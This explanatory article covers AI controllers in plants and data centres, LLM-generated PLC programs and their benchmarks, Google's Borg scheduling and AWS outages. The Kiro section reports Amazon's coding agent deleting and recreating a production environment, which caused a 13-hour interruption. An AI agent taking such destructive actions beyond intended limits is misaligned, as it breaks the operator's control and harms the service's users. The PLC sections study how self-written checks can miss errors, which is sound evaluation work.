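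The engineers trained the controller on a simulator of the column and checked its behaviour against plant data, including data from past faults. When they couldn't explain what it did, or saw no clear saving in energy, they retrained it. For the next six months the controller only recommended settings. Operators reviewed them and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS.

On 17 January 2022 the team let the controller move the valves itself. It ran for 35 days without anyone taking over manually, and all the product met its specification. Over the following year it kept working as the outdoor temperature varied by about 40 °C. ENEOS formally adopted it in March 2023.

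The operators are now on the loop, meaning they supervise the controller and can stop it and return to ordinary DCS operation. The plant's alarms, interlocks and emergency shutdown equipment still work separately. "The AI model was never the only safety barrier," Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS told a Yokogawa conference in 2026.

In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. An off switch offers less protection if operators feel they need permission to use it. Once the AI is off, they also go back to adjusting two valves by hand, up to 96 times a day, so someone at the plant has to remember how.

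More than one version of the controller may have been used over the four years. Yokogawa (2023) says that the same model stayed in use after changes to the plant during a maintenance shutdown. The company later wrote that a new, more stable version took over after a shutdown in spring 2022. Both statements can be true if they refer to different shutdowns. Staff were also building another version to hold the level within 2% of its target instead of 5%.

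Yokogawa has since installed several controllers of this kind at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. They run the unit that uses an amine solution to remove acidic gases from natural gas. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* reports that the method needs no predefined model, but also that engineers trained the controllers on a detailed simulator, so a model is needed for training though not for operation. Engineers introduced the controllers one part of the unit at a time and left the existing safety functions and interlocks in place.

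### Cooling Google's data centres

In 2016 Google's AI company DeepMind trained neural networks on data-centre sensor readings and used them to recommend settings for the cooling equipment. Operators checked and applied the recommendations, but found that this took too much effort. In 2018 Google let the system send its settings directly to the equipment.

Every five minutes the system collects readings from thousands of sensors. Its neural networks predict how much energy different combinations of settings would use, and the system picks the combination with the lowest predicted use that stays within the safety limits. This method is closer to model predictive control with a learned model than to the Yokkaichi controller, which learned the valve movements directly.

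The system discards actions whose effects it cannot predict with enough confidence. The data centre's own control system then checks every instruction against limits that the operators have set. Operators can turn off AI control at any time. The cooling then switches automatically to conventional rules, which makes the override easier than the one at Yokkaichi.

### Advice at Evonik

Computer models recommend settings at the German company Evonik's plants in Marl and Antwerp, which process hydrocarbons with four carbon atoms, but people still apply those settings. According to the trade magazine Chemical Processing, Evonik's engineers used more than a million simulations to build the models, which combine AI with equations for heat and chemical reactions. When the raw material changes, the models can recommend operating conditions within seconds, while an ordinary simulation can take too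 long to be useful.

One model supports a dashboard for the distillation of 1-butene. Operators review its recommendations before they adjust the process, so a recommendation has no effect unless they act on it. Evonik is working on sending the results to the control system automatically. If Evonik also drops the review, the operators will be "on the loop", able to intervene but no longer approving each change.

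### What the savings measure

| System | Reported saving | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Yokkaichi column | 40% less steam | Steam that operators had used to hold the level by hand |
| Google data centres, direct control | 12% less cooling energy at first, about 30% after nine months | The same sites before AI control, per unit of cooling |
| Fadhili gas plant | 10–15% less steam and amine, about 5% less power | No baseline given; preliminary results |
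| Evonik's 1-butene column | 6% less steam a day | The period before the dashboard |

The 40% saving at Yokkaichi is the largest in the table, but it covers only the steam for one task at one column. If that task used a tenth of a plant's steam, the plant would save 4%. The saving was also measured against manual control, which leaves more room for improvement than a well-tuned automatic controller. ENEOS chose the column for that reason, and Sakura advises against replacing conventional controllers that already work well.

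Evonik's 6% is more modest, and its researchers published their method in a journal. But the figure still comes from comparing results before and after the dashboard arrived in late 2024, so a change in the raw material or the amount produced could account for some of the difference. Switching a system on and off at random times would give stronger evidence.

Google and DeepMind later tested learned cooling control at two commercial sites with the building-equipment company Trane. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports savings of about 9% and 13% over the existing rule-based controls. Those figures may be a better guide for a building that already has competent automation. Nearly all these results come from companies that sell or use the systems, which have little reason to publicise a controller that saved nothing.

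### When the sensor is wrong

Every controller described so far relies on its measurements. The Swedish research institute RISE tested what happens when a measurement slowly becomes false, the Swedish electronics magazine Elektroniktidningen reported in November 2026. Researchers had AI agents monitor a timber dryer in a simulated sawmill. The agents could diagnose faults and request actions within fixed limits. A humidity sensor then began to drift from the true value. None of the AI models RISE tested identified the fault, no alarm went off, and the simulated timber was damaged.

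Elektroniktidningen does not name the models or say how many runs they had, and it mentions no human operators facing the same fault. The experiment therefore shows that agents can miss a drifting sensor, but not how often they do or whether people would do better. The fault is ordinary. R&D World's *Fact: All Humidity Sensors Drift* (2009) explains that a humidity sensor, unlike a temperature sensor, has to expose its internal structure to the air.

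The tank shows why such a fault is hard to see. Let the level sensor read too high by an amount *b*, so that

displayed level = true level + *b*.

The PID controller brings the displayed level to 200 centimetres, so if the sensor reads *b* centimetres too high, the true level is 200 − *b*. If *b* starts at zero and grows by 1 centimetre an hour, the tank is 24 centimetres low after a day, while the screen still shows almost exactly 200. The controller's integral term hides this error because it removes lasting errors only from the displayed level. A low-level alarm that uses the same sensor doesn't go off either.

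More advanced controllers have the same weakness. A predictive controller may detect that the level reading does not quite match its model, but many such controllers treat a steady mismatch as an unmeasured disturbance and compensate for it. A learned controller treats the false reading as part of the plant's state and outputs an action that would suit a fuller tank. Even an attentive supervisor has no better information if they see only the screen.

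An operator who compared the flows in and out of the tank would catch a sudden large fault but not this slow drift. The missing 24 centimetres amount to 480 litres, while 864,000 litres pass through the tank in a day. A flow meter with an error of 0.5% would be wrong by 4,320 litres a day, nine times the missing amount.

A measurement that does not share the fault can expose it. Another level sensor, of a different type, would show 176 where the first shows 200. The disagreement reveals that one of them is wrong, and a third sensor usually shows which. An operator can also check a gauge at the tank, or take a board out of the dryer and test it. Safety instrumented systems have their own sensors partly for this reason.

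RISE wants to give agents more context about each sensor reading, such as what the sensor measures, where it sits, its unit, and which values are plausible. For example, 50 °C is normal in a timber dryer but alarming in a cooling system. This context should help agents spot implausible readings. But a drifting sensor can stay within the plausible range for a long time, and an agent needs another measurement and an instruction to compare the two to catch the drift. The work is part of a project that runs until April 2029 with 11.8 million kronor in public funding, according to Vinnova's *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability*.

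### How far the newest agents may act

The controllers at Yokkaichi and Google act by themselves, but each has a narrow job with numerical limits. Most of the new industrial agents built on language models monitor more of the plant but have less control over it. Emerson (2026) sells five of them for power stations and waterworks. If a steam turbine's start-up stalls, one agent looks for the step holding it up and recommends a correction. Others sort alarms by importance or look for equipment that is wearing out. The operator decides what to do in each case.

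Emerson's newest agents, from December 2026, work less directly with the machinery. They run process simulations and refinery plans when a user asks, according to Processing Magazine's *Emerson advances industrial AI platform with new agentic capabilities* (2026). TechTarget's *Industrial AI agents are not autonomous equipment* finds that agents in industry mostly coordinate work, for example by choosing which technician to send. It reports that few companies use them in production, partly because they can answer the same question differently each time.

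Some suppliers let the customer decide how much an agent may do. A crew of agents from Sight Machine (2026) starts by making recommendations, and the manufacturer may later allow it to control particular settings. In NVIDIA's (2026) design for a factory agent, developers define which decisions need an operator's review. In its example, a camera on a circuit-board line reports a defect. The agents arrange a second inspection, have a robot take the board away for repair, and look for the cause. They then write a report that recommends a correction to the production line, but they do not make the correction themselves.

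In October 2026, Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise announced agents that will "recommend or initiate corrective actions" in control-system monitoring, cybersecurity and energy use, Chemical Processing reports. Staff are to keep control of critical decisions. A buyer would need to know which decisions count as critical, because staff might learn of other actions only after the agent has taken them.

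Makers of control systems are also adding AI to their main products. In June 2026, Honeywell introduced a system for "autonomous control room operations" at the chemical company Borouge International, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026). In November, Yokogawa made AI functions standard in the new version of CENTUM, the control system at Yokkaichi, according to its *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) ("Development and launch of CENTUM R7.02, with support for AI control and an AI estimation function").

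A company that wants to give an agent more authority over a plant will probably review the agent's record of recommendations first, as ENEOS did for six months. The record covers only what happened during the trial, so if every sensor worked, the company still won't know how the agent would respond to a false reading. Engineers can find out beforehand by adding a slow drift to one sensor in a simulator, as RISE did.

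## How AI writes the programs that control machines

Every controller in a plant follows a program that somebody had to write. Much of this work is turning ordinary prose into logic, and language models can now do a good deal of it. Their published success rates range from 24.5% to 98.6%, mostly because researchers have measured different things.

### From a written description to a program

When a company orders a new plant, an engineering contractor writes a control narrative, a document that describes how the plant should behave and can run to more than 500 pages. It comes with a list of sensors and actuators, and often with piping diagrams. Control engineers turn these documents into a program for the PLC or DCS.

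Koziolek, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Spec2Control*, who work for the control-system maker ABB, use the example of a neutralisation reactor in a fertiliser plant. One sentence of the narrative allows acid into the reactor only while it is between 20% and 90% full. As logic, this is an interlock:

acid allowed = (level > 20) AND (level < 90).

An engineer usually builds a control program from function blocks, which are ready-made, tested pieces of program. For example, the engineer might take a block for a level sensor, set its alarms at 20 and 90, and connect it to an acid controller's block so that either alarm stops the flow. The result is a function block diagram, which looks like a circuit drawing and runs on the controller in a repeating cycle. Engineers can also write programs as text, in languages such as Structured Text.

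An engineer takes an hour or two to turn one section of a narrative into a diagram, and extensive testing follows. The engineer also has to notice if the contractor left something out or contradicted an earlier page. Large installations have thousands of diagrams, and a mid-sized plant may need ten engineers for more than a year.

### Spec2Control

ABB's Spec2Control goes from the narrative to a running program in seven steps.

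| Step | On the neutralisation reactor | Who or what does it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan | Decide to process the narrative section by section | Engineer, in the prototype |
| 2. Extract | Take out the reactor's section, with 3,826 characters and 10 device names | Fixed code; a language model can shorten the text |
| 3. Gather context | Pick the block types, recognise the control strategy, find existing logic | Language model; engineer decides if its confidence is low |
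| 4. Generate logic | Create and connect the blocks, add settings, interlocks and alarms | Language model |
| 5. Convert | Turn the model's notation into a drawn diagram | Fixed code |
| 6. Review | Correct, extend and test the diagram | Engineer |
| 7. Run | Load the program onto the controller | Engineer |

In the fourth step, the model answers a series of prompts, one for creating the blocks, another for connecting them, and so on. It writes in a compact notation without graphics. The reactor's finished diagram has 11 function blocks, 32 connections and 24 settings, and includes a controller that keeps the two inflows in a fixed ratio. Because the model mostly connects blocks that people have already tested, it has fewer ways to go wrong than if it wrote everything from scratch.

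The ABB team tested Spec2Control with OpenAI's GPT-5 on 65 plant sections from ten narratives, covering sites including refineries, a paper mill and a steelworks. Customers' narratives are confidential, so the team had a language model write realistic ones from textbooks and piping diagrams. Control engineers checked these narratives, and experts also reviewed a reference diagram for each section.

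GPT-5 recognised the right control strategy in all 65 sections. It got 98.6% of the scored connections and 168 of 173 alarm settings right. In one error, it sent a valve's feedback signal to a controller that should not have received it. Some of the wrong alarm levels were not in the narrative.

The scored connections are only a small part of each diagram. GPT-5 got 204 right, which implies about 207 in all, or three per section, while the reactor's diagram alone has 32. The team left out the "glue logic" of ANDs, ORs and timers between the main blocks because there are many correct ways to build it, and also considers it especially hard to check.

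The estimate that Spec2Control saves 94–96% of the labour was calculated, not measured by timing engineers at work. The team put the median time for reviewing a section at 42.8 minutes and assumed that drawing it by hand takes two to three times as long, or 86 to 128 minutes. With Spec2Control, an engineer would spend about 5 minutes on simple corrections, so the saving is between 1 − 5/86 (94%) and 1 − 5/128 (96%). The calculation leaves out review time because the section must be reviewed either way. With review included, the engineer needs 48 minutes per section instead of 128 to 171, a saving of 63–72%.

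Koziolek and colleagues give several other reasons for caution. They did not run the generated logic against simulated sensors and actuators. Their narratives may have had fewer gaps and contradictions than real ones, and their block library was simpler than a commercial one. The test also left out rare control strategies and sequences such as start-up and shutdown. In trials on real ABB projects, including a desalination plant, the generated logic maintained its quality for self-contained sections with a single strategy, but each block library needed its own prompts.

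### What a 1.4% error rate means

In a plant with 5,000 connections, an error rate of 1.4% would leave about 70 of them wrong. If the errors are independent of one another, the chance that a diagram with *n* connections contains none is

0.986ⁿ.

A diagram with 32 connections, like the reactor's, has a 64% chance of containing no errors, so about a third of such diagrams would contain at least one. Engineers have to check them all because nobody knows which ones are wrong. For a diagram with 1,000 connections, the chance of no errors is less than one in a million. At the ABB team's estimate of a minute per connection, checking 5,000 connections takes 83 hours.

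The figure of 70 is very rough. Three errors in 207 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.3% to 4%, or 15 to 200 wrong connections, and the glue logic may have a different rate. It also matters which connections are wrong. An error in a signal to a display may be only a nuisance, but if the reactor's high-level alarm is not connected to the acid controller, acid can keep flowing into a full reactor. The plant could run normally for months before the level reached 90% and exposed the fault.

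### Running the programs in a simulated plant

*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, October 2026) tests AI-written programs on simulated machinery. The benchmark has 100 tasks for programs in Structured Text. An easy task might be to push one product out of a pocket, and a hard one to coordinate assembly, inspection and rework on a shared turntable. After each PLC cycle, the simulator moves the machinery according to the program's outputs, and the new positions determine the next sensor readings. The researchers ran each program under several conditions, such as a faster or slower gripper, for a total of 473 cases.

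The table gives OpenAI's GPT-5.5 separate scores for task success and safety violations, because a program can finish the job while breaking an interlock, or fail without endangering anything. The violation rates cover only programs that ran.

| Difficulty | What the program has to coordinate | Motion control: success | Motion control: violations | Material handling: success | Material handling: violations |
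|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | One function | 73% | 2% | 98% | 0% |
| Medium | Several functions of one job | 76% | 7% | 93% | 2% |
| Hard | Independent jobs that share equipment | 16% | 65% | 28% | 32% |

With both groups combined, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84.0% of easy cases, 84.1% of medium ones and 24.5% of hard ones. Shared equipment may not be the only reason for the drop, since the hard motion tasks also average 128 signals, compared with 9 for the easy ones. Doubling the time allowed raised the overall success rate by only 1.3 percentage points, so slowness was not the main problem.

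A program can give the right commands in the right order and still fail because its timing is wrong. In one of the tasks, a gripper may take anywhere from 0.10 to 0.20 seconds to grip a workpiece. A program that tells the gripper to close, waits 0.15 seconds and then commands a lift will leave the workpiece behind if the gripper needs 0.18 seconds. A better program waits for the sensor to confirm the hold before lifting.

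A check that only reads the program's text can easily miss this. Kim and colleagues therefore measure the execution gap, which is the share of cases that go wrong even though the program passed a check beforehand:

execution gap = accepted cases with a failed task or a safety violation / all accepted cases.

The check in this study examined only each program's form and its inputs and outputs. GPT-5.5 wrote three programs for each task, 1,419 in all. Of these, 1,393 passed the check, but 520 of those (37.3%) then went wrong.

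The other models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.5-Plus. In this direct setting, every model had one attempt to write its program, without tools or test results. GPT-4o, from 2024, succeeded in 2% of all cases, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, in 63%. Stronger models are now available, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. The 24.5% on hard tasks is therefore a poor guide to what the best current agents can do, especially if they can run their programs in a simulator and correct them.

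### A misreading shared by a program and its checks

Kim and colleagues also tested four systems that add checks to the process of writing the program, each using GPT-5.5 as its language model. One was Agents4PLC (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), which divides the work among several language-model agents. Some plan and write the code, and others test it. The system also turns the written requirements into precise properties. A model checker, a program that examines every possible sequence of inputs, then tries to prove that the code satisfies those properties.

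In one easy task, a gripper holding a workpiece had to release it onto a receiver. A sensor called X22 confirms that the receiver has received the workpiece. GPT-5.5 took the signal to mean that the receiver was ready, and wrote a program that opens the gripper only when X22 is on. But X22 comes on only after the gripper has opened:

- in the program, the gripper opens only if X22 is already on;
- in the plant, X22 comes on only if the gripper has already opened.

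Both start in the "no" state, so neither can ever change. In the simulation, the gripper stayed shut for all 1,600 cycles, under each of the three conditions tested.

The program had nevertheless passed its formal checks. GPT-5.5 had also written the properties being checked, one of which required X22 to be on whenever the program commanded the gripper to open. The model checker could not find the deadlock because it had no model of the plant. It let X22 switch on at any time, and in sequences where X22 did, the gripper opened as intended.

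Agents4PLC had derived the properties from the requirements without seeing the code, but the check was not independent because the same language model interpreted the same description both times and made the same mistake. A chip-design agent that fills a gap in its specification with a guess can likewise write that guess into its own tests. In the Agents4PLC case, though, the specification stated what X22 meant.

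Eleven of the 100 programs passed Agents4PLC's formal checks, and in the plant they succeeded in 37 of their 40 cases without a safety violation. The gripper program accounted for all three failures. Passing the checks was therefore fairly good evidence that a program worked, although the eleven tasks may have been easier than average. The gripper program shows how such an error can get through, but one example is little evidence of how often that happens.

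Checks written by people can be wrong too. In *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), PLC engineers audited 117 tasks from the Agents4PLC benchmark and found defects in the answer checks of 43.

Running the program on a simulated plant reveals the gripper error at once, because the workpiece never moves. This works only if the simulator doesn't contain the same mistake. If GPT-5.5 had also written the simulator and made X22 come on when the receiver was ready, the program would have passed in simulation too.

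### Why more checking did not help

None of the four systems did consistently better in PLCWorld than GPT-5.5 alone. AutoPLC's success rate was 1.9 percentage points higher than that of a matching set of programs GPT-5.5 wrote alone. LLM4PLC, SemaPLC and Agents4PLC did worse by 3.2, 5.7 and 8.3 points. With only one program per task, all four differences could be due to chance.

One likely reason is that the strictest checks rarely finished. Agents4PLC's formal checks timed out on 69 of the 100 tasks. LLM4PLC's timed out on 63 and hit tool errors on another 23. LLM4PLC's only formal pass was for a model of the plan, which GPT-5.5 had written separately from the final program.

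The checks that did finish were often too easy to pass. Ninety-four of AutoPLC's programs compiled without errors, but compiling doesn't test how a program controls a gripper, and 179 of the 452 cases for those programs still ended in a failed task or a safety violation. Checks also improve a program only if they lead to corrections. In a smaller test of 18 tasks, AutoPLC revised its first program in only two and LLM4PLC in five.

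SemaPLC, from the Chinese manufacturer Midea and its robot maker KUKA, did much better in its developers' own tests. It runs each program on a live controller, feeds it test inputs and compares the outputs with the requirements. If the program is edited, its earlier passes no longer count. In one case, a refinery controller had to use a setpoint of 500 when the flow was low and 2,500 when a sensor failed. The program compiled but used 2,500 for both. A test with low flow exposed the error, and SemaPLC fixed it.

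With the smaller model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, adding the checks one by one raised the score for correct behaviour from 23.1 to 54.1 out of 100. Much of that gain came from programs that had previously failed to build or run. GPT-5.5 seldom writes such programs, which may be why the same kind of checking helped it so little in PLCWorld. Kim and colleagues also adapted all four systems to their benchmark and limited the systems' budgets, so the original versions might do better.

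### Why the two studies do not conflict

Spec2Control's 98.6% and PLCWorld's 24.5% measure different things. The ABB team checked whether the main connections in a diagram matched what experts would draw, while Kim and colleagues checked whether a whole program did its job under every condition tested. A diagram with one wrong connection out of 32 is still 97% correct, but that error may prevent the machine from starting.

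The jobs also differ. Most of ABB's sections hold a temperature, flow or level steady, using blocks that contain the difficult parts. PLCWorld's machines have to carry out steps in the right order, whereas the ABB team left out start-up and other sequences.

Tu and colleagues come closest to linking the two studies. They turned ABB's 65 plant sections into Structured Text projects, had AI systems write the missing logic, and ran it. All the programs SemaPLC produced with GPT-5.5 compiled, but they scored only 65.4 out of 100 for matching a reference program's outputs. The average over seven language models was 52.2. The experiment did not test Spec2Control itself, and the scoring is harsh because an output that differs slightly from the reference counts as wrong. But the results suggest that a program's structure is a poor guide to its behaviour. Among the three older systems, LLM4PLC had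 the best average score for structure and the worst for behaviour.

### What engineers still do

KUKA's engineers already use SemaPLC, which cuts PLC development time by an average of 45%, according to their internal project reports. That is well below ABB's estimate, but it comes from real projects and covers debugging as well as writing. Engineers still test the program at the plant and put it into service.

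In April 2026, Siemens launched the Eigen Engineering Agent, a commercial agent for PLC programming (Robotics and Automation News, 2026). Siemens says that more than 100 companies have tried it and that it completes tasks two to five times faster than manual work. The agent checks its own output against the project's requirements before an engineer sees it. Siemens gives no error rates, and a buyer should ask whether those checks rely on the same interpretation of the requirements as the code.

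Rockwell Automation plans to release a competing product, FactoryTalk Conductor, in early 2027. It will connect AI agents to controller software and a simulator, so engineers can test proposed changes before the real machines use them, according to iProUP's *Cómo la IA empieza a programar máquinas en fábricas*.

*From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) describes an assistant built at the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-INA. It has four levels of access: chatting, writing code, compiling it and loading it onto the programmable logic controller (PLC). The engineer has to trigger compiling and loading separately, so a conversation about a program cannot start a machine.

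Researchers demonstrated an AI programming assistant on a machine that sorts coloured discs. The assistant had the list of signals, their labels and the existing programs, but the researchers still had to explain where the disc magazines were, what the sensors showed when a magazine was full, and which way the conveyor belt ran. They have tried the assistant on only this machine and have not yet measured how often its programs work.

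## How computers manage other computers

A data centre is a building full of servers, the computers that run websites, databases and AI models for users elsewhere. A large one has too many servers for people to start every program and deal with every breakdown by hand. Software does most of this work, and it can stop, copy or move a program within seconds.

### Declaring a desired state

The operator of a modern data centre specifies what should be running, called the desired state, but not the steps for getting there. Control software repeatedly compares the desired state with the actual state and acts to correct any difference. The same kind of feedback loop keeps the level in a tank at 200 centimetres, but here the target is a list of programs.

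Suppose an online shop receives 900 requests a second, and one copy of its program can handle 200. Five copies would be enough, but the operator asks for six, each on a different server, in case one fails. Then one server's power supply burns out.

1. A health checker sends each copy a test request every ten seconds. When one copy has missed three in a row, the checker marks it as unhealthy.
2. The load balancer, which shares out the incoming requests, stops sending any to that copy. The other five now handle 180 a second each.
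3. The controller subtracts the five healthy copies from the six desired and orders one more.
4. A scheduler picks a server with enough free capacity and starts the program there.
5. When the new copy answers its test requests, the load balancer begins to use it.

The shop loses some requests in the first half-minute and then runs normally. A technician can replace the power supply next week. Nobody approves any of these steps, so the operator is on the loop.

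The controller responds the same way whatever made a copy stop, so the same loop also handles a crashed program or a cut cable. But it relies on the health check being right. If the health checker loses its network connection, all six copies appear to have failed, and the software may take six healthy copies out of service. The controller also carries out mistaken targets. If an operator types 0 instead of 6, it shuts down every copy and the shop goes offline.

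### Placing thousands of jobs

Google's data centres use a system named Borg to decide which server runs which job. *A Reference Architecture for Datacenter Scheduling* (2018) describes how a central program, the Borgmaster, manages a large group of servers through a small program on each. For each job in the queue, Borg first rules out the servers that cannot run it, for example because they have the wrong type of processor. It then scores the rest and picks the one with the best score.

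Several schedulers work through the queue in parallel without reserving servers while they choose, so two may give the same space to different jobs. If they do, Borg returns all the jobs involved to the queue, according to *A Taxonomy of Schedulers* (2025). The schedulers have to repeat some work, but none has to wait for another.

People make the problem harder by requesting more than they need. According to the same survey, users overestimate in over 90% of cases, and up to 98% of a requested resource can go to waste. The Borgmaster therefore measures what each job uses and lets less urgent work use the rest. If the original job needs its capacity back, Borg stops the less urgent work.

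Capacity can also go to waste because a job needs both processor cores and memory. A server with 48 gigabytes of free memory but no free cores can't take another job, and engineers call that memory stranded.

### A scheduling rule that engineers can read

Google reduced this waste with AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that improves programs with an evolutionary algorithm in which language models propose the changes. For Borg, it scored each new version in a simulation of Google's data centres based on records of past workloads. AlphaEvolve began with the scoring rule then in use and arrived at

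score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*).

Here *c* is the share of a server's free processor capacity that the job would take, and *m* is the share of its free memory. The last two terms add up to 2 when *c* and *m* are equal, and to more when they differ. The rule therefore favours servers on which the job would take similar shares of both. The table shows three servers that could take a job needing 4 cores and 16 gigabytes.

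| Server | Free before | *c* | *m* | Score | Free afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 cores, 32 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 | 4 cores, 16 GB |
| B | 5 cores, 64 GB | 0.8 | 0.25 | −4.6 | 1 core, 48 GB |
| C | 16 cores, 64 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.5 | 12 cores, 48 GB |

Server B scores worst because it would have plenty of memory left but only one core to use it with. A and C are equally well balanced, but C scores better on the first two terms because it is emptier.

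Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. Google had by then used it for more than a year. The figure is the company's own, but it comes from measurements across its working data centres, which agreed with the simulation.

Google preferred the short program to a neural network, which it had used for placing chip components, because the program scored servers better and because engineers can read it, predict its behaviour and correct it. An engineer can see from the formula that only four numbers affect the score, and that a job requesting no processor capacity would make the rule divide by zero. Finding a case like that in a neural network could take a lot of testing. In *Learning Virtual Machine Scheduling in Cloud Computing through Language Agents* (2025), researchers could likewise read the scheduling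 rules a language model wrote and recognise older human ideas in them, such as a bonus for filling a server almost completely.

A bad rule could also do only limited harm, because the rule only ranks servers that Borg has already found able to run the job. It could waste capacity, but it could not put a job on a server that can't run it.

Google has since applied AlphaEvolve to other parts of its infrastructure. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system took two days to find better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, a task that had taken people months. It also cut extra writes to storage in Google's Spanner database by 20%. In each case, a computer could measure whether a new rule was better.

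### AI agents on infrastructure work

Borg applies AlphaEvolve's rule without a language model. Some AI companies also have agents do infrastructure work directly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, estimates that the company's agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a new model. The estimate was 35% for launching a training run and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds a figure of 43% for building research infrastructure.

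One likely reason for the gap is that monitoring mostly means reading measurements and reporting problems, while serving code has to work with a large existing system. Even at 79%, about one in five monitoring tasks fails. TechRadar also reports that work can look finished but contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

Across all research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. OpenAI warned that part of the increase may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026).

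Some engineers want to go further and put agents on call, so that an agent responds first when a system fails and wakes a person only if it gets stuck. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, points out that this would make the agent a controller, because operations work consists of actions that keep a system healthy. The controller would be extremely complex, and Hochstein expects some very strange failures.

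### How Amazon's software deleted an address

Much simpler controllers can already fail in ways that are hard to foresee. On the night of 19 October 2025, DynamoDB, a database service run by Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), became unreachable in Northern Virginia because two copies of one automatic process had interfered with each other. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how.

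A program connecting to DynamoDB first looks up the service's numerical address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address book. DynamoDB has many load balancers, and the set in use changes often, so software keeps the address records up to date. One program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan listing the load balancers to use. Three others, called Enactors, run in separate locations and copy the newest plan into the records. AWS uses three so that updates continue if one fails.

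That night one Enactor was unusually slow. The plan numbers below are invented, but the order of events is the one AWS gives.

| Step | Slow Enactor | Fast Enactor | Plan in DynamoDB's main record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that plan 10 is newer than the plan in use, then starts work | Not yet involved | 9 |
| 2 | Keeps retrying at other addresses | Applies plan 30 to every address | 30 |
| 3 | Reaches the main address and applies plan 10 | Begins to clean up very old plans | 10 |
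| 4 | Continues | Deletes plan 10 | None |

The slow Enactor had checked the age of its plan only once, at the start, and that check was out of date by the time it changed the main record. The fast Enactor then deleted plan 10 for being old, although it had just come back into use. Engineers call this a race condition because the outcome depends on which process acts first. Borg's schedulers can also make conflicting choices, but Borg checks for conflicts afterward.

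The next plan should have repaired the empty record, but the deletion had left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply any plan, so people had to repair it. They identified the cause within 50 minutes and restored all the address records after 2 hours and 37 minutes. Some of their tools depended on DynamoDB and had to be fixed first.

The whole disruption lasted fourteen and a half hours because the failure had upset other automatic systems. One of these manages the physical servers that AWS rents out, and checks in with each server every few minutes to renew a record called a lease. These checks needed DynamoDB, so many leases had expired by the time it recovered. The manager then tried to renew so many at once that its attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers tried several remedies, and at 4:14 a.m.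 they began to limit new requests and restart parts of the manager. By 5:28 every server had a lease again.

AWS's software then put new servers into service before their network settings had arrived. As a result, load balancers that were working properly alternately failed and passed their health checks, and the software kept removing them and putting them back. This overloaded the health checker, which set off an automatic response that took even more working capacity out of service. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched that response off, and the healthy load balancers returned to service.

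AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It is also adding a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove after failed health checks. The limit will work even if nobody can tell at the time which checks are false.

### When an AI agent made the change

In December 2025 AWS had a much smaller interruption involving an AI agent, which lasted 13 hours. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro change a system, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to The Standard. A senior Amazon employee told the Financial Times that the engineers had let the agent work without intervention, and called the result "entirely foreseeable", The Stack reports.

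Amazon rejected this account in a public reply, attributing the interruption to user error, "not AI". It said that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same effect. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, and only in one of 39 regions. No customers contacted Amazon about it. The company told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". It also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, according to The Decoder.

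These explanations are compatible, because the permissions made the deletion possible and Amazon did not dispute in its reply that Kiro carried it out. A person with the same permissions could also have deleted the environment, but it is hard to know how likely that was. Amazon now requires a second person to review requests for access to production systems, the ones customers use, but a person may not review each change an agent makes afterwards.

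### The outages of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, several large organisations had serious outages within a week. The organisations and US officials gave a different cause for each outage, according to Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026) and the Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026).

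| Organisation | Stated cause |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | A hidden defect in a network fix, combined with a surge in traffic and reduced server capacity |
| Federal Aviation Administration | A router, installed while a contractor was replacing copper lines, flooded the air traffic network |
| JPMorgan Chase | A software bug that affected internal hardware |
| Apple | An internal update |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Maintenance; the director of national intelligence blamed a security patch |

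The government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were linked or that anyone had attacked the systems. Microsoft also said that AI agents had not caused its outage.

AI is connected to the outages more indirectly, through the security flaws it finds. Microsoft's November security release addressed 1,235 flaws, up from 63 a year earlier. A researcher at the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the general increase to AI. Every flaw needs a patch, which can itself break something. That seems to have happened at the NSA, where some systems did not restart properly after patching. The rush to patch is at most a plausible background cause of the other outages. The writer in Observer, who advises technology executives, suspects that overworked staff played a part in some of them but has no inside knowledge of any.

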